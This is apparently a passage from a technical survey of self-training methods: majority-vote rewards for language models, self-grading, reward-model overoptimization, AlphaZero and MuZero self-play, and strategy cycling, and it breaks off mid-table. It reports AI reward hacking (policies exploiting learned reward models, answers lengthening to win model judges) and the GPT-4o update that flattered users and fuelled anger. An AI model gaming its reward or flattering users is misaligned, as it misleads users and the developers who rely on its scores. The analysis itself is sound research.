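Here $s_e$ is the typical size of one problem's sideways error, and $s_g$ is the typical size of its true-label contribution. The number $\rho_e$ measures how well the errors line up across problems, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for the true-label contributions.

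Suppose the sizes are equal, the votes are wrong on 30% of problems, and $\rho_g=0.02$, close to the measured value. If the errors have nothing in common ($\rho_e=0$), misdirection is 0.22 with 256 problems and 0.08 with 2,560, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the errors line up as well as the true signal does ($\rho_e=0.02$), misdirection is 0.35 with 256 problems and 0.31 with 2,560, and it never falls below 0.3. A bigger batch removes errors specific to individual problems, however common, but not errors that the problems share.

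The measured votes were an example of the harmless case. At the start of training, the true-label contributions in Qwen3-4B-Base had an average alignment of 0.022 on problems where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The vote errors had an alignment of at most 0.0004, similar to that of a purely random reward.

Comparing directions takes some care, because two updates from true labels also differ if they use different problems. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the problems in half, compared updates across the halves, and corrected for the noise that comes from sampling problems. On their corrected scale, 1 means that the expected updates point the same way, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative value means that they point apart. Votes scored between 1.00 and 1.01 on all five models they tested, which had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. (Sampling error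 can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

### Random errors and errors with a shared cause

Wilson and colleagues ran the sharpest test, which kept the number of errors fixed and changed only their pattern. They took true labels and flipped some verdicts at random, so that some correct rollouts got 0 and some wrong ones got 1. If 30% of verdicts flip, a correct rollout receives a 1 with probability 0.7 and a wrong one with probability 0.3, so the expected difference between them falls from 1 to 0.4. Subtracting the average reward removes the 0.3 that both have in common, so the expected update is 40% as long as before and points in the same direction. The measured direction was also unchanged at every flip rate up to 30%.

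Then they flipped the same share of verdicts, this time choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones on every problem. The errors all falsely taught the policy that short answers are better. The update's agreement with the true direction was 0.77 with 10% of verdicts flipped, 0.29 with 20%, and −0.13 with 31%, so at 31% the update pointed slightly away from the goal.

They also scored several other rewards on the same rollouts of Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

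| Reward | Verdicts that differ from the answer key | Agreement with the true-label direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True labels, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels, about 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Answer with the most total confidence | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Confidence alone, adjusted for length | not a yes-or-no verdict | 0.969 |
| Reward model | not a yes-or-no verdict | 0.982 |
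| Length alone | not a yes-or-no verdict | −0.415 |

The confidence-based rewards and the reward model fall slightly but measurably short of 1 because each one gives higher scores to a certain kind of answer on every problem. This bias is systematic, so no amount of averaging removes it.

Full training runs by Rahman and colleagues support the idea that errors specific to each problem do limited damage. They replaced some true labels with the model's most common wrong answer and kept those labels fixed. With up to 30% of labels corrupted, test performance stayed close to normal in most settings. The Qwen models still performed well on mathematics and science at 70%. Performance degraded once half the labels were wrong for the Llama models, and for a Qwen model on graph puzzles, which it had seen little of before. So averaging protects some models much more than others, a difference that does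 not follow from the batch argument alone.

### Where true labels still win

Updates from votes and from true labels can point the same way at every step and still produce different models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems in the same order, once with votes and once with true labels, for 26 steps of 256 problems each. On 500 held-out problems, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers started at 74.7%. After 20 steps it was 77.2% with votes and 84.5% with true labels. The accuracy of a single answer differed less, rising by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true labels. Training on votes mostly made the policy give its most common answer more often, while true labels did more to change which answer was most common.

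Training on majority votes changed the model's most common answer on some problems. Of the 134 hardest held-out problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of those had a right one after 20 steps, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Training did not include these problems, so the improvement must have come from what the model learned on others. Sharpening the answers to each problem separately, as the agreement rule does by squaring the odds each round, cannot explain this.

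Doubling the batch did not close the gap between the two runs, which suggests that misdirection within single steps is not the cause. The vote errors also carried over slightly between steps, with an average cosine of 0.03 between errors from different steps, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true-label updates. Over the nine steps examined, the accumulated error grew a little faster than a random walk would and much more slowly than the real signal. This drift is small, but nine steps are too few to show whether it stays small.

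### When voting helps and when it drifts

The collapse that Shafayat and colleagues report is consistent with the cancellation that Wilson and colleagues report. Wilson and colleagues trained their voted run on about 6,700 problems (26 steps of 256), while the voted DAPO run of Shafayat and colleagues peaked after between 6,400 and 9,600. The models, batch sizes and problem sets differ, so the match is only suggestive, but the shorter experiment may have stopped around the point where the longer one started to go wrong. Wilson and colleagues also report that the randomness of their voted policy's output rose sharply after step 15, a stretch they did not analyze. Highly random text was one of the symptoms of collapse on DAPO.

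Their account also suggests how a collapse could begin. At first, the policy's wrong answers differ from problem to problem, so their effects cancel. If the policy comes to favor one answer, such as 1 or 0, across many problems, that answer starts to win votes on them. Those votes all push the policy in the same direction, so the next round strengthens the preference. Neither group tested this directly.

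On this evidence, voting works best when the starting model already gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, when its mistakes vary from problem to problem, and when training is short. The loop drifts when many wrong answers share a cause, such as a misconception absorbed from the training text or a habit that makes the model's answers agree. Wilson and colleagues expect a similar failure when the loop revisits the same problems until errors accumulate.

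Some remedies limit the influence of the votes. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with true labels, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. This kept nearly all of the gain, because accuracy on the other test sets peaked at almost the same step. The procedure then includes an external check, though one that needs very few labels.

Another remedy is to take the votes once, from the original model, and keep them fixed, so that the policy cannot change the labels by changing its habits. In the experiments of Shafayat and colleagues, this kept training stable and performed about as well as fresh votes did at their best. Fixed votes are safer than fresh ones over hundreds of steps, but they give a weaker signal per step. At step 20 of a run by Wilson and colleagues, votes from the original model had a correct majority on 33% of problems, against 35% for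 fresh votes, but delivered only 63% of the correct update, against 98%.

Restricting training to easy problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of DAPO on which the original model's answers agreed most often, a subset that can be chosen without labels. The policy did not collapse in three full passes over this subset, and it did about as well as a policy trained with true labels on all of DAPO. Rewards quickly settled at around 0.9, so the policy could gain little more by making its answers agree more often. The researchers warn that collapse could still happen with longer training.

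### Models that grade their own text

Voting works only when a program can compare the answers, so it cannot be used for essays, advice or most conversation. A model can still score its own text, using its internal probabilities or writing out a grade.

The simplest internal score is *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the answer's tokens. A confident answer scores high whether or not it is right. When Rahman and colleagues used self-certainty as the only reward, performance collapsed in every setting they tried. Even the mathematics model that coped with voting broke down after about 200 steps.

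Zhang and colleagues score the reasoning as well as the answer. They split a rollout into steps, and after each step they compute how likely the model is to give each final answer found among its rollouts. *Consistency* is the share of steps at which the rollout's own final answer is the most likely. *Volatility* measures how late in the reasoning another answer was still more likely. Correct rollouts tended to settle on their final answer early and keep it. Rewarding high consistency and low volatility, with a bonus for unusual reasoning steps, brought Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 51.2% on competition mathematics, compared with 51.8% for one standard method that used true labels.

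This score is harder to game than a vote, because the reasoning has to lead to the answer. But its consistency part has the same weakness as voting. If every rollout gives 0, there is no other answer to compare with, so every rollout counts as perfectly consistent. The bonus for unusual steps works against that outcome.

A model can also judge its own answers to open-ended requests by writing grades for them. Yuan and colleagues trained a model for two rounds on its own grades. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, rose from about 10% to about 20%. The model's grades also came to agree with human rankings slightly more often. But its answers more than doubled in length, and model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so some of the gain in win rate may reflect length rather than quality. The model improved less on mathematics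 and reasoning.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up by Wu, Yuan and colleagues, had the model judge its own grading too, and added a rule that favors shorter answers when grades are close. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, so longer answers are unlikely to explain the gain. But both experiments ran for only a few rounds and measured progress mainly with other language models, so they provide little evidence on whether the answers became more accurate.

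### Reward models as stand-ins for users

People's ratings add information the model lacks, but the policy usually learns only from a reward model's predictions of those ratings. *Reward-model over-optimization* happens when the predicted ratings keep rising during training after the real ones have started to fall.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimizing answers against a learned reward model. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, optimized answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores peaked and then fell.

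They described the curves with the distance $d$ between the optimized policy and the original, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If one samples many answers and keeps the one that the small model rates highest, the large model's score is approximately

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it is approximately

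$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how much the first steps help, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the policy reaches outputs that the small model scores wrongly. In the first formula, the real score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons postponed the decline. In reinforcement learning, a penalty on distance raised the small model's score at a given distance but didn't measurably improve the large model's, so it had much the same effect as stopping early.

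A reward-model result from Wilson and colleagues may help explain how the decline starts. On mathematics, a recent reward model had an agreement of 0.982 with the true-label direction, a tilt of about 11 degrees. Majority vote can be further off on a single batch, and at step 20 of their run the voted update was 14 degrees from the true-label one. But the vote's error points in a different direction each time, while the reward model's tilt comes from a bias that applies to every problem, so the tilt adds up over repeated steps. The measurement covers only the start of training, so it doesn't show how the tilt changes as the policy learns to exploit it.

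### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its May 2025 account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, describes how the model also validated users' doubts, fueled anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

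The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an additional reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

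If the explanation is right, the ratings failed the same way the length rule did in Wilson and colleagues' experiments. Unrelated mistakes average out over millions of ratings, but a mild preference for agreement does not if many users share it.

OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model in a trial appeared to like it. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't easily detect that the model has learned to please them. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive numbers. Afterwards it said that it would add such an evaluation to its release process and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when other measurements look good.

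## How AlphaZero learns from game outcomes

AlphaZero started with random moves and learned to beat the strongest chess program of its time by training only on games against itself and their results under the rules of chess.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position $s$ and returns two outputs, $(\mathbf{p},v)=f_\theta(s)$. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability to each possible move. The number $v$ estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). The parameters $\theta$ start at random, so both outputs are uninformative at first.

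### One round of training

Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries out continuations and stores the positions it meets in a tree. In training it runs 800 simulations per move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it. At every step it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

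$$Q(s,a)+c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that took move $a$, $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions they reached, and $c$ sets how widely the search explores. The search tries moves with a high $p_a$ early. The second term shrinks as visits accumulate, so after many simulations the choice depends mostly on $Q$. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, or the rules determine it if the game is over. The search then updates the averages along the path.

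The share of simulations that went through each move becomes its new probability in $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Suppose there are two legal moves, and the network gives the poor one a probability of 0.8 and the good one 0.2. If positions after the poor move average −0.2 and positions after the good one average 0.6, then with $c=1.25$ about 766 of the 800 simulations go to the good move, which raises its probability from 20% to 96%.

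The program picks its move at random in proportion to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and plays both sides this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result $z$, which is 1, 0 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Each position goes into the training data with its $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and its $z$, and training reduces the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

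The first term moves $v$ towards the result. If the network valued a position at 0.6 and the player lost, the term is $(-1-0.6)^2=2.56$. Averaged over many games, the term is smallest when $v$ equals the average result from that position. The second term is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, so the network learns to immediately propose the moves that the search took 800 simulations to find. The last term, with a small constant $\lambda$, discourages large parameters.

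The updated network guides the search in the next games. Better values and move probabilities make the search stronger, and a stronger search gives better targets. This only works if the search plays better than the network that guides it, and the gap can be very large. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured this gap in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only program from which AlphaZero descends. Its network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.

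### Games played and results

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game on thousands of Google's specialized chips, for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. Training took 44 million games and 9 hours for chess, 24 million games and 12 hours for shogi, and 21 million games and 34 hours for Go.

AlphaZero then played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. Critics objected to the playing conditions, as the Chess Programming Wiki notes. In December 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported a longer match. Each player had three hours plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on as many processor cores as in the computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91.2% of its shogi games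 against Elmo, the reigning computer champion, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero, this time after 13 days of training. In chess, it examined about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

### What the rules supply and what the model supplies

Only some of the ingredients of this loop come from outside the model:

| Ingredient | Source |
|---|---|
| Legal moves, and the position after each move | Rules |
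| Value of a finished position inside the search | Rules |
| Result of the game, $z$ | Rules |
| Value of an unfinished position inside the search | Network |
| Target for the move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ | Search guided by the network |
| Opponent | The same network |
| Positions in the training data | The program's own games |

The target $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is therefore a kind of pseudo-label, because nobody checks that the move the search ranks highest is the best one. Without game outcomes, the loop could collapse in the way majority voting can. If a network valued every unfinished position at 0, a search that never reached the end of a game would also return 0 for every move. If training then used the search's values as the target for $v$, there would be no error to correct. A win or loss provides an error, because it sets the target to 1 or −1 whatever the network predicted.

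The model also affects which games the program plays. If the policy wrongly ruled out a move, the program would never learn what happens after it. To prevent this, the program adds random noise to $\mathbf{p}$ at the start of each search and samples its moves instead of always playing the one it rates highest. Both measures widen the range of positions the program visits, but neither guarantees that it will reach any particular one.

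To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that its search evaluated as lost, so the outcome $z$ of those games came from the network's own estimate. To limit the resulting errors, Silver and colleagues had the program play 10% of games to the end regardless, and used those games to set the resignation threshold so that it could have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned.

### How a correction travels back from the end

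As an example, suppose White can force checkmate in three moves in a chess ending. The positions W3, W2 and W1 are named for the number of moves White still needs. In each, White can play the winning move or a careless move that lets Black draw. After the winning move in W3 or W2, Black has one legal reply, which leads to the next position in the series. The untrained network wrongly values all three positions at −0.5, but happens to value drawn positions correctly at 0.

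The search in this example looks only one White move ahead, to keep the arithmetic short. It puts 90% of its simulations on a move that looks clearly better and splits them evenly when two moves look about the same.

In the first round, the search at W1 tries the winning move and reaches checkmate. The rules score that position as 1, so the network's wrong value for W1 has no effect. White mates in 90% of the games that reach W1, and the average result there is 0.9. At W2 the winning move leads to W1, which the network still values at −0.5, so the search prefers the draw. Only 10% of games from W2 continue to W1, so the average result from W2 is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. From W3 it is $0.1\times0.09$, or about 0.01.

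If retraining makes $v$ match these averages, the values develop like this:

| Position | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | −0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| W2 | −0.5 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| W3 | −0.5 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

In the second round, the search at W2 finds that the winning move leads to a position worth 0.9, and 90% of games now take it. At W3 the winning move leads to a position worth 0.09, about the same as a draw, so half the games take it. The search at W3 doesn't put clearly more weight on the winning move until the third round, when W2 has the value 0.81. The network's move probabilities follow the search, so the next search starts with more weight on the winning move. The values stay below 1 because White still plays a careless move 10% of the time, and $v$ measures the results of the policy as it plays. As the visits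 concentrate on the winning moves, the values approach 1.

A real search with 800 simulations looks several moves ahead and would find a short mate like this in one round. The same process matters for wins too far ahead for the search to find. A wrong $v$ can change which moves the program plays, but it can't become its own target, as it can in bootstrapping.

Early in training, most positions are far from a finished game. *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) calls a training example "uninformed" when the network is still poor and the search reaches no finished positions. A program of this type learned faster when the examples likely to be uninformed were left out, so that training began with endgames. AlphaZero's openings are consistent with this. In the run that *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) examined, the training data began with a million positions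 from random games, and the program's choice of first moves stayed close to uniform for 25,000 training steps. Then it settled quickly, and moving the king's pawn to e4 was fully accepted within about 10,000 more steps. First moves are the furthest from the end of the game, so one would expect them to settle late, though opening frequencies alone can't prove that this is the reason.

The rules determine who won the game, but not whether the loser had a better move. If both copies of the program overlook the same defense, White keeps winning from a position it should not win, and $z$ keeps confirming the wrong value. Blind spots of this kind later let opponents defeat strong Go programs.

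### Why two-player board games suit this method

Chess, shogi and Go are *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and games of *perfect information*, in which both players see the whole position. In such a game every position has a definite value under best play. Write $s_a$ for the position after move $a$. The value to the player whose turn it is satisfies

$$v^*(s)=\max_a\big(-v^*(s_a)\big),$$

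with the rules supplying the values of finished positions. The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is equally bad for the player who allowed it. In principle, one can work out every value by starting at the ends of all possible games and going backward.

This gives training a fixed target that depends only on the rules. A policy that always picks a move with the highest value in this formula can't lose a two-game match in which the players swap colors. If the first player's value at the start is $v^*$, the policy scores at least $v^*$ when it goes first and at least $-v^*$ when it goes second, for a total of at least zero. This holds against any opponent, so the policy can be trained without information about its future opponents.

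Other games lack one or more of these properties. In a three-player game, two players can cooperate against the third, and there may be no policy that guarantees a player an even share. In two-player poker an unbeatable policy exists, but a player cannot find it by valuing each visible situation separately, because the right bet depends on which hands the opponent would have played the same way. Silver and colleagues say their method applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information.

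Playing against a copy of itself also gives the learner an opponent of the right strength. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains why this matters with the Elo model, in which the chance $P$ of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in rating. The slope of that function, which measures how much a small gain in skill changes the results, is proportional to $P(1-P)$. Against an equal, $P=0.5$ and $P(1-P)=0.25$. Against an opponent 800 points weaker, $P$ is about 0.99 and $P(1-P)$ is about 0.01, so the learning signal is about 25 times weaker. A beginner that loses every game to a champion has the same problem. If AlphaZero trained against such mismatched opponents, nearly every position would lead to the same result whatever move it chose, and its search would have little information for choosing between moves.

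A learner that plays against a copy of itself always faces an equal opponent, because the copy improves whenever the learner does. A beginner can beat the early copies, but later ones play well enough to punish subtle errors. AlphaGo Zero's games show a similar progression. After three hours of training, it focused greedily on capturing stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of keeping groups of stones alive and claiming territory, and by 70 hours its games were balanced, with several battles at once.

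Balduzzi and colleagues point out that progress through self-play depends on the assumption that a player that beats the latest version also beats the earlier ones. In some games this assumption fails, and self-play cycles through strategies without improving overall.

### Testing each new network, or not

AlphaGo Zero checked part of this assumption directly. After every 1,000 training steps, a candidate network played 400 games against the best network so far, with 1,600 simulations per move. The candidate replaced that network and generated the next self-play games, in batches of 25,000, only if it won more than 55% of those 400 games.

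The margin made it unlikely that a candidate would pass by luck. Two equally strong networks would each win 200 games on average, with a typical deviation of 10, so an equal candidate had only about a 2% chance of passing. But small improvements usually failed too. A candidate that would win 52% of games in the long run had about an 11% chance of passing. The test also compared the candidate only with the current best network, so it could not detect a loss of skill against older ones.

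AlphaZero dropped AlphaGo Zero's test for candidate networks. It continually updates a single network and always generates games with the latest parameters. A bad update can therefore affect the next games, but their results go straight into the training data without waiting for a candidate to pass. AlphaZero scored 61% against AlphaGo Zero in the 2018 match, so the test is not necessary for strong play. The match does not measure the effect of removing the test, because the programs also differed in other ways. For instance, AlphaGo Zero, unlike AlphaZero, used the symmetries of the Go board to get eight training examples from each position.

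### MuZero learns the effects of the rules

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, the next program in the series, which still learns from the results of real games but does not use the rules inside its search. One part of its network turns the position into a list of numbers, a second computes how a move changes that list, and a third predicts move probabilities and a value from it. The search simulates games entirely within these lists. The real game supplies the legal moves at the current position, but nothing inside the search rules out illegal moves, and the search can even continue past checkmate. MuZero also has to predict the value of a finished position inside the search, which AlphaZero takes from the rules.

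In board games, MuZero still trains on the real result of each game, scored −1, 0 or 1. Training uses five-move stretches of stored games and adjusts the network's predictions along the moves actually played to better match the search probabilities and the final result. If the learned model misjudges a line and the program plays into it, the game continues under the real rules, and training uses the outcome to correct the prediction.

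MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. In Go, its learned model also still worked well in searches about a hundred times longer than those it trained with, where small errors could have accumulated. So, at least in these games, a learned model can replace the fixed rules inside the search, as long as training still uses real game outcomes.

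For Atari video games, which can last half an hour and give points along the way, Schrittwieser and colleagues used a different target. They added up the real points from the next $n$ steps and then the search's own value estimate for the situation after them:

$$z_t=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n}+\gamma^{n}\nu_{t+n}.$$

The $u$ terms are real points, $\gamma=0.997$ discounts later ones slightly, and $\nu$ is the search estimate. Using $\nu$ in the target is bootstrapping, so here the target depends partly on the model. MuZero still set new records for the average score over 57 games. But longer searches stopped helping after about 100 simulations per move, and the researchers tentatively attribute this to the learned model being less accurate than in Go.

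### What nobody has proved

If a program could store an exact value for every position in a separate table entry, the endgame example would become a proof by induction. Suppose the program has the right value for every position that is at most $k$ moves from the end. A search one move deep then picks the best move in every position $k+1$ moves from the end, and playing games out from those positions gives their right values too. If the program visits every position and stops exploring when it measures the values, it reaches perfect play after at most as many rounds as the longest game has moves.

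AlphaZero meets none of these conditions. Chess has about $10^{47}$ possible positions, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), and AlphaZero trained on fewer than 3 billion samples from the positions its games reached. The network has to estimate the values of the rest from those samples using shared parameters, so correcting one value can make another worse. Silver and colleagues therefore call the method *approximate* policy iteration. Each round estimates how good the current play is and then improves it, but the network only approximates both steps.

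In a zero-sum game, the value estimate from Monte Carlo tree search is guaranteed to converge to the value under best play as the number of simulations grows without limit. This guarantee applies to a single search and doesn't establish whether repeated retraining on searches of 800 simulations converges to the same value.

The evidence that the whole loop works is experimental. AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly in training, without the swings or sudden forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect, and Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero reached similar strength in every independent run. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers a partial explanation. It argues that in games like Go, cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A are common among mediocre players but rare near the top, so a program that gets strong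 enough has fewer cycles to get caught in.

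## Cycling and forgetting in self-play

The rules of a game always identify the right winner, but a win shows only that one player beat one opponent. A program that trains against itself can therefore cycle through the same strategies.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example of cycling. Suppose a program always plays rock. When it trains against a copy of itself, it learns to play paper, which wins every time. Against a copy that plays paper, it learns to play scissors, and against scissors it learns to play rock. After three rounds it is back where it started. Every game was scored correctly and every version beat the one before it, so a developer who tracked only those wins would see steady progress.

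A player who picks among the three moves at random, with equal probability, would do better. This strategy is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, which in a two-player zero-sum game where both sides have the same options is a strategy, or a random mixture of strategies, that no opponent beats on average. The program in the example never settles on the equilibrium, because there is always a single move that beats its latest version.

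### Transitive and cyclic strength

Balduzzi and colleagues separate two kinds of strength. Write $\phi(v,w)$ for the result when player $v$ meets player $w$, with a positive number for a win, a negative one for a loss and zero for a tie. A game is *transitive* if every player has a rating $f$ such that

$$\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w).$$

In a transitive game, a higher rating helps against everyone, so the choice of training opponent doesn't change what counts as an improvement. A game is *cyclic* if each player's results average to zero over all possible opponents, so that wins against some players always come with losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

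Their example of a purely cyclic game is the *disc game*. Each player is a point $v=(v_1,v_2)$ inside a circle, and the result is

$$\phi(v,w)=v_1w_2-v_2w_1.$$

This equals the product of the two players' distances from the center and the sine of the counterclockwise angle from $v$ to $w$. A player therefore beats everyone less than half a turn counterclockwise from it and loses to everyone less than half a turn clockwise. If rock, scissors and paper sit at 0°, 120° and 240° on a circle of radius 1, then rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock, each by 0.87. If all three sit halfway to the center, the margins shrink to 0.22.

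The best reply to a player on the edge is the point a quarter turn clockwise from it, so self-play with full best replies cycles from $(1,0)$ to $(0,-1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and back to $(1,0)$ in four rounds. Smaller steps also circle. A gradient step of size $\eta$ against a copy of itself moves the player from $v$ to $v+\eta(v_2,-v_1)$, at right angles to its position, so its distance from the center grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ at each step until it reaches the edge. The player at the center ties with everyone and is the only one that nobody can beat, so self-play moves away from the safest strategy.

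### The spinning-top hypothesis

Most games that people play to test their skill combine both kinds of strength. Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesize that the strategies in such games form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents the number of strategies of similar strength that beat one another in cycles. There are few ways to lose to everybody and few ways to play almost perfectly, so the shape is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

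The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In the proof, each player signals an identity number with its early moves, reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves, and then plays to win or lose according to a prearranged table. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. No person would play this way, but the proof shows that the rules of Go allow cycles.

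The researchers tested the shape on nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and the video game StarCraft II. For each board game, they created about 1,000 players by varying the strength and random choices of search programs, including some that tried to lose, and recorded the result of every pairing. They then sorted the players into layers. The top layer contains the players used in the Nash equilibrium of the whole group. Removing those players and solving again gives the next layer, and so on.

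In all nine games, the largest layers were in the middle range of strength. In Colonel Blotto, a game designed by theorists in which two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, the layers instead kept growing as strength increased. Go was tested only on tiny boards, so the result for full-size Go is an extrapolation. The StarCraft players all came from a single training system that taught later players to beat earlier ones, which would make the earliest players look weak in any game.

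The width of a layer determines how many opponents a learner needs. Suppose every strategy in a layer beats every strategy in the layers below, and a program accepts a new version only if it beats every opponent in a pool. If the pool contains a complete layer, the new version must come from a higher one. A version from a lower layer would lose to the pool, and a version from the same layer would already be in the pool and would have to beat itself. If the pool lacks part of the layer, the new version may be one of the missing strategies, in which case the program hasn't moved up a layer.

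A program of middling strength needs the most opponents to train against, and a strong one needs few. Real games satisfy the layer condition only on average, so this is more an explanation than a guarantee. A program that starts by imitating human games can skip much of the middle range of strength, where it would need the most opponents.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the effect of pool size in simulation. They started with a pool of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest available player that beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training reached the strongest players in almost all the skill games. No pool was large enough in the disc game, while a single opponent was enough in a purely transitive game.

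### Cycles in human chess

These players were all programs, but in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in over a billion online chess games between people. They sampled games from each month, divided the players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as one strategy, and averaged the results between bands across both colors. Layer sizes and the number of three-way cycles both peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 and fell towards the top and bottom. In a simulation like the one above, training converged once the pool held 50 or more strategies.

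That is also the range in which most players' ratings lie. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck there because there are so many counter-strategies to learn. The overlap can't show this, since ratings would also bunch around the average in a game without cycles. The method may also exaggerate the shape. Where the sample had no games between two rating bands, the researchers filled in the result that the Elo formula predicts. These predictions are always transitive, so using them removes cycles wherever players are scarce, mostly at the extremes.

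### Forgetting

*Forgetting* means losing to opponents that one used to beat. Cycling involves forgetting, because a program that moves from paper to scissors starts losing to rock, which it used to beat. But a program can also forget in a game without cycles. If its opponents stop using an opening, later training may overwrite its response to that opening, since all of its skills share the same parameters. In that case one player can handle both the old and the new opponents, and practice against the old ones can bring the skill back. In a purely cyclic game no single strategy beats all the others, so the player needs a mixture of strategies.

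Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) observed both cycling and forgetting in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*. Their game was ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors in which each player could remember the last three rounds. They trained one policy with each of several methods for choosing opponents, saved 100 versions of each policy during training, and had every pair of versions play 30 games.

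The policy cycled when it trained only against its latest version. Each saved version beat the ones just before it but alternated between wins and losses against older ones. When the policy trained against the newer half of its history, it showed forgetting, as it beat those versions but tended to lose to the ones just outside that window. Training against the whole history came closest to the ideal, with each version beating most earlier ones. These results come from one run per method, though Hernandez and colleagues describe them as representative of many runs.

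They also compared all 100 versions from each method as a set, with each set playing its best mixture. By this measure, training against the latest version did about as well as the other methods, or better. The policy had quickly passed through rock, paper and scissors, so although no single version combined all three, the set could play a mixture of them, which is hard to beat.

### Training against the average of the past

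*Fictitious play* uses this fact. In each round, the program finds the best reply to the average of all its past strategies, not only the latest, and adds that reply to the pool. Here is how it works in rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock. Each score is the average wins minus losses per game against the pool. When two replies are equally good, the program takes the one it did not just play.

| Pool (rock, paper, scissors) | Score of rock | Score of paper | Score of scissors | Reply added |
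|---|---|---|---|---|
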